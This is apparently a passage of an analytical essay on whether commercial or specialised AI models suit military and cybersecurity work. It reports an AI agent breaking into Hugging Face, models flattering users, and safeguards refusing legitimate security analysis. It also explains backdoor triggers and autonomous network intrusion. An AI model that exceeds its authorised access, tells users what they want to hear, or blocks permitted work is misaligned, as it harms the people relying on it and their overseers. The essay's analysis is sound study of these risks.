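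Start-ups also say that commercial models lack military knowledge. Andrew Markoff, co-founder of Smack Technologies, argues that models like Claude can't work out which munitions, sensors and aircraft are needed where, down to the second. Smack has raised $32 million to build an alternative. Markoff offered no measurements to support his claim. Planning an operation to the second is also largely a scheduling problem, which a general-purpose model could pass to a scheduling program. The US Army is developing its own AI models and tools for soldiers' practical problems through Project Aria. Military knowledge may well make a model's answers more accurate, but it would not necessarily make them less sensitive to small changes in input.

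Brittleness could matter more in the field than in an office. Soldiers write in a hurry, use many abbreviations and lose parts of messages in transmission. Training on military text would make a model familiar with terms such as CASEVAC (casualty evacuation). But further training normally leaves the tokeniser unchanged, so the typo "CASEVCA" would still reach the model in the same unfamiliar pieces. A military chatbot also accepts as many different inputs as a commercial one, so its owners can't test a larger share of them. Pete Walker of the defence company IntelliGenesis warns that big models tend to tell users what they want to hear, so the slant of an analyst's question can affect the answer. Defense One points out that buying from a company run by veterans doesn't solve this.

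### Tampered training data

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that armies may need to keep their AI systems separate from commercial models. AI companies train on huge collections of web pages, where an attacker can plant misleading examples. The companies also rely on many people to label data and rate answers, and any of these people could introduce errors by accident or on purpose. Military systems normally have to be traceable, meaning that every component is documented from its origin onwards, and the paper argues that commercial models can't meet this requirement.

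Tampering can make a model look extremely brittle. A model with a hidden "backdoor" behaves normally until a certain phrase appears in its input, then gives the answer the attacker wants. Random testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. If the trigger were a string of eight lower-case letters, it could be any of 26⁸, or about 209 billion, strings. A test of a million different strings would have about a 1 in 200,000 chance of including the right one.

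Fine-tuning on military documents is not a reliable remedy, because a backdoor in the original model may survive it. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore want governments to assess whether they can build military models without any commercial sources. They concede that such models would still make mistakes and could leak their training data. Their case is mainly about security and gives little reason to expect that these models would answer reworded questions more consistently.

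Khlaaf repeated the criticism in 2025, when the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. She said in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that commercial models pose a much greater safety and security threat than purpose-built military ones. One of her examples was xAI's Grok, which praised Hitler after the company changed its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). This is good evidence that a supplier can change a model's behaviour overnight, but it doesn't compare Grok with a military model, which also needs instructions that someone could change.

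When DefenseScoop asked how the Pentagon had checked the models, a defence official said the department would assess risks while building prototypes, but gave no details of any tests. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, called that answer a missed opportunity to talk about testing. He also asked how anyone would know if China had corrupted the training data. The contracts, which later became public, had the companies help forecast the risks of their own products, citing the companies' expertise in such forecasting. Khlaaf told The Intercept that this claim of expertise was dubious.

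In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that military AI should meet the same kind of risk limits as other dangerous technology. They cite an early proposal for nuclear power that set the upper limit at one death a year per 10,000 people. A limit like this would make rare failures matter, including those caused by odd wording. If an army allowed one dangerous error in 10,000 uses, testers would need about 30,000 representative cases in a row without such an error, by the calculation used earlier for free-text models. This would apply to both commercial and military models.

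### Two military models against GPT-5

The company EdgeRunner AI published the more favourable of the two comparisons. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. They compared the fine-tuned model, EdgeRunner, with GPT-5 on four sets of military questions, at three levels of reasoning. The table shows how many more errors EdgeRunner made than GPT-5 at the same reasoning level, calculated from the published figures. A minus sign means fewer errors, and bold marks statistically significant differences.

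| Test | Questions | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combat arms (mainly infantry) | 180 | −5% | −27% | **−35%** |
| Combat medic | 446 | −8% | +32% | **+69%** |
| Cyber operations | 142 | +24% | +39% | −9% |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | **+5%** | **−5%** | **−5%** |

EdgeRunner won three of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied seven. FitzGerald and colleagues call this parity, but a tie here often means only that the test was too small to detect a difference. On the cyber questions, even 39% more errors could have been due to chance. The clear loss on combat medicine at high reasoning is serious because those mistakes could lead to deaths.

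The company keeps the questions and the absolute scores secret for national security reasons. A 5% reduction in errors could therefore mean that the error rate fell from 40% to 38% or from 2% to 1.9%. Another AI model graded the answers. Three of the four test sets came from a modified version of the process that generated the training data. This may have favoured EdgeRunner, although army officers checked the questions and the researchers removed close matches. A former army cyber expert wrote the cyber questions from scratch, and neither model had a significant lead on those.

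The study better supports the argument about networks. On a high-end MacBook Pro, gpt-oss-20b produced 95 tokens a second, compared with 155 for GPT-5 over the internet, so a soldier with a good laptop could use a model of this size offline. On a lighter MacBook Air, it produced 23 tokens a second.

Park, In and colleagues (2026) made the other comparison in *SALUTE*. The South Korean defence company Hanwha Systems, where three of the researchers work, provided nearly all the funding. The team started with the base version of Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained it first to predict text from US military publications (about 107 million tokens), then to answer military questions using 255,000 examples, and finally to favour good answers over flawed ones. Including general text and examples at every stage helped the model keep its other abilities.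 The test had 973 multiple-choice questions and 2,638 that needed written answers, which another model graded from 0 to 100.

| Model | Multiple choice | Written answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, base version | 72.0% | 56.0 |
| Salute-LLM (the military version) | 86.0% | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 78.1% | 62.8 |
| GPT-5 | 92.2% | 72.3 |

Military training clearly helped Salute-LLM, which beat both the model it came from and a general model nearly four times its size. It still made almost twice as many multiple-choice errors as GPT-5 (14.0% against 7.8%). GPT-5 helped to filter the test questions by removing those whose answer key it marked as wrong, which probably raised its score. The test may also have favoured Salute-LLM, because the questions came from the same process as its training questions, though from different passages.

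Specialising Salute-LLM had the side effect of making it worse at following instructions. It scored 71.0% on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, compared with 76.3% for the ordinary chat version of Qwen3-8B. This matters for the Pentagon, which has complained that commercial models may "not follow instructions". Park and colleagues release their model for research only and advise against using it in real operations.

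Neither study's main results include reworded or misspelled questions, so the results can't show whether military training makes a model less sensitive to such changes. The nearest evidence is from medicine, where fine-tuning didn't reliably make small models less sensitive. EdgeRunner 20B and gpt-oss-20b would be a well-matched pair for a similar test. Both military models also inherit whatever was in the training data of the general models they came from, so they still carry the risk of tampering that worries Khlaaf.

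### The case for the most capable model

US policy has moved towards commercial models. Ondrejka (2026) reports in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 commits the government to giving national security staff the most capable models "without delay". Lawfare also describes a Pentagon memo stating that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Brittleness could be among the risks that the Pentagon has decided to accept.

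The largest trial of this approach is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for commercial models. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) reports that it gained 1.7 million active users in about six months, more than 42% of the defence workforce. Joshua Marcuse, who wrote the essay, works for Google, one of the suppliers. His figures show that staff want the tools, but they don't measure how reliable the answers are. Users have built 100,000 custom agents on the platform with little or no programming. If most of these are general-purpose models with added instructions, their behaviour may depend heavily on how each user worded those instructions.

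Marcuse mainly argues that government customers should get the same products as everyone else, at the same time. On 19 May 2026 Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the public and the Pentagon on the same day. A military with its own models would have to do much more work to keep up. FitzGerald and colleagues did more than 40 full fine-tuning runs while developing EdgeRunner 20B. Suppose an army had 50 narrow models, and each needed ten training runs and 1,000 test questions checked by officers. Replacing the underlying general model would then take 500 runs, and the officers would have 50,000 questions to keep up to date. But a military that didn't update its models would fall behind. EdgeRunner's rival in October 2025 was GPT-5, but by November 2026 OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra. Frequent updates also make work for users of commercial models, because each new version can respond differently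 to the same wording and needs new tests.

Commercial models can also refuse legitimate military or security work. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, safeguards blocked the work because the evidence contained attack code. The team then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Ondrejka, whose company sells planning software to military commands, uses the case to argue for giving approved defenders fuller access to American models. GLM 5.2 is a general-purpose model, so the team benefited from the absence of those restrictions rather than from specialisation in security.

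The June memorandum also calls for a test range for national security AI. Ondrejka wants military planning tools tested there with incomplete intelligence and poor communications, because such tools can fail without anyone noticing until a crisis. Testers could measure brittleness directly at such a range by giving each model the same situation in several wordings.

### Models trained to find software flaws

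Small security models have had the same kind of success as small military ones. Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, released in 2025, is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained further on text about cybersecurity. Cisco reported that the model matched Llama 3.1 70B, which is almost nine times its size, on some security tasks, such as assigning a reported flaw to the right category. These tests measured knowledge and did not check whether the model's answers change when a question is reworded.

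Computer code allows a much cleaner test of brittleness than ordinary language. A programmer can rename a variable, add a comment or insert lines that never run, and the program will still do the same thing, with any security flaws intact. Nobody has to judge whether the meaning has changed, as they would with a rewritten medical question.

In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2024), Niklas Risse and Marcel Böhme used edits of this kind to test six machine-learning systems that classify a function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) as flawed or safe. The systems relied heavily on features unrelated to the flaws, and they did worse when the researchers changed those features. Training on rewritten code helped only with the kinds of rewriting used in training. The systems also couldn't reliably tell a flawed function from its repaired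 version.

This is some of the strongest evidence that a narrow task does not make a model robust to small input changes. The systems had one task and only two possible answers, but they accepted any code as input, and the same program can be written in countless ways. The finding applies to the detectors of that time, which were far less capable than current models.

### Can small models match Claude Mythos?

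In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected partners. The model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. According to Anthropic, the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had done this only twice in several hundred attempts on flaws in the Firefox browser. The company attributes the improvement to general progress in coding and reasoning, not to special training in security.

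AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws, disputed that defenders needed such a model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight cheaper models the pieces of code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. All eight, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, detected the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The other flaw, in OpenBSD, was subtler. Only GPT-OSS-120b explained it fully, and Kimi K2 explained it partly.

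A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the code after FreeBSD's developers had fixed it. Fort tested six models three times each on both the flawed and the fixed code.

| Model | Found the flaw in the original code | Recognised the repaired code as safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
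| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The models raised false alarms in 12 of the 18 runs on repaired code. Like replacing "max" with "min" in a programming problem, a repair is a small edit that should change the answer. A program that labelled everything as flawed would also have found the original flaw every time, so the perfect scores in the middle column don't by themselves show that the models can tell flawed code from repaired code.

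False alarms matter even more in a real search, because nearly all code is safe. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and five contain a serious flaw. A model that finds all five but raises a false alarm on 1% of the others will produce about 100 false reports, or 20 for every real flaw. Fort accepts this point and argues that the software around the model has to filter out the false reports.

Large models can fail in the same way. Fort also tested more than 25 models on a short program that seems to put a user's text into a database command but discards it. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek R1 correctly followed what happened to the text, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and most versions of GPT-5.4 did not. GPT-OSS-120b, the best model in the table, also failed. One short program isn't enough to rank models, but these results suggest that a model that does well on one security task may do poorly on another.

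Semgrep, another security company, objected that Fort had made the search too easy. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models searched whole files for the same two flaws, and each model made eight attempts per flaw. Three were leading commercial models (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and the other two were DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. A model named the right function as its main finding and explained part of the problem in only 3 of the 80 attempts, and no model fully explained either flaw.

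The models did much better when Semgrep gave them only the function containing the flaw. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of the FreeBSD problem in all 16 attempts, which is better than Semgrep's summary suggests. The two companies' results are therefore compatible. Ordinary models can often recognise a flaw when given the right few lines, but finding those lines is much harder. Vidoc Security reported progress on several of the Mythos flaws with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 when its software split the code into sections first. Those are large commercial models, so the result is not evidence about how small ones would perform.

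Results on real software are mixed. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that Mythos also found about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Earlier AI tools led to more fixes, but Stenberg notes that they had easier bugs to find. Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, counts five flaws credited to AISLE and one to Anthropic in an April 2026 release of the encryption software OpenSSL. Such counts also depend on how long each company searched. Epoch AI found that reports of serious flaws across 21 major organisations were 262% above the 2025 level in May 2026. This fits Anthropic's account but doesn't isolate the effect of one model.

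None of this evidence compares general models with specialised ones. Mythos is a general-purpose model, and so were nearly all the cheaper models in Fort's tests. The exception, Codestral, specialises in writing code, not in security. The specialised part of AISLE's system is the software that chooses which code to examine and checks the results. The company can swap the model inside it.

### Restricted access is not specialisation

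According to Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the two are the same underlying model despite their different names. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

A security team with access to Mythos 5.2 should therefore meet fewer refusals, but the underlying model has the same knowledge, and there is no reason to expect a typo to affect it less. Fable's safeguards could add some brittleness if a slight rewording decides whether a legitimate question is answered or blocked. Comparing Fable and Mythos on the same reworded requests would measure this directly, since the safeguards are the main difference between them.

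### An attack on a test network

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute have since shown that general-purpose models have become much better at breaking into computer networks. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that its designers had reviewed for security. Easier tests contain a deliberate way in, but this one didn't, so a model had to find its own. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded, but the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

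The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use Astra to break into a real company.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a separate test in which the model's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. Smaller open-weight models may soon come close to this performance. In tests covering progress up to February 2026, the AI Security Institute found that they trailed the best models in cyber tasks by less than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025. It warns that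 this gap may not predict how soon they will match the best models' later gains.

Zero Energy provides some indirect evidence about brittleness, although it wasn't designed to test it. An attack that lasts for hours involves many steps, and the model has to deal with error messages and other text that wasn't written with it in mind. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate is probably at least 78% (0.78¹² = 0.05). If a run took 500 steps, the chance of a fatal mistake at each step would have to be below about 1 in 2,000 (0.9995⁵⁰⁰ = 0.78). Astra must either make very few serious mistakes or recover from most of them.

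During a long task, a model has chances to notice that something has gone wrong and try again, but it has none when a commander or analyst asks one question and acts on the answer. All 12 runs also used the same network. The institute could test how much Astra depends on surface details by renaming the computers and rewording the instructions, much as Aithos changed the employer's name in its test of a trading agent.
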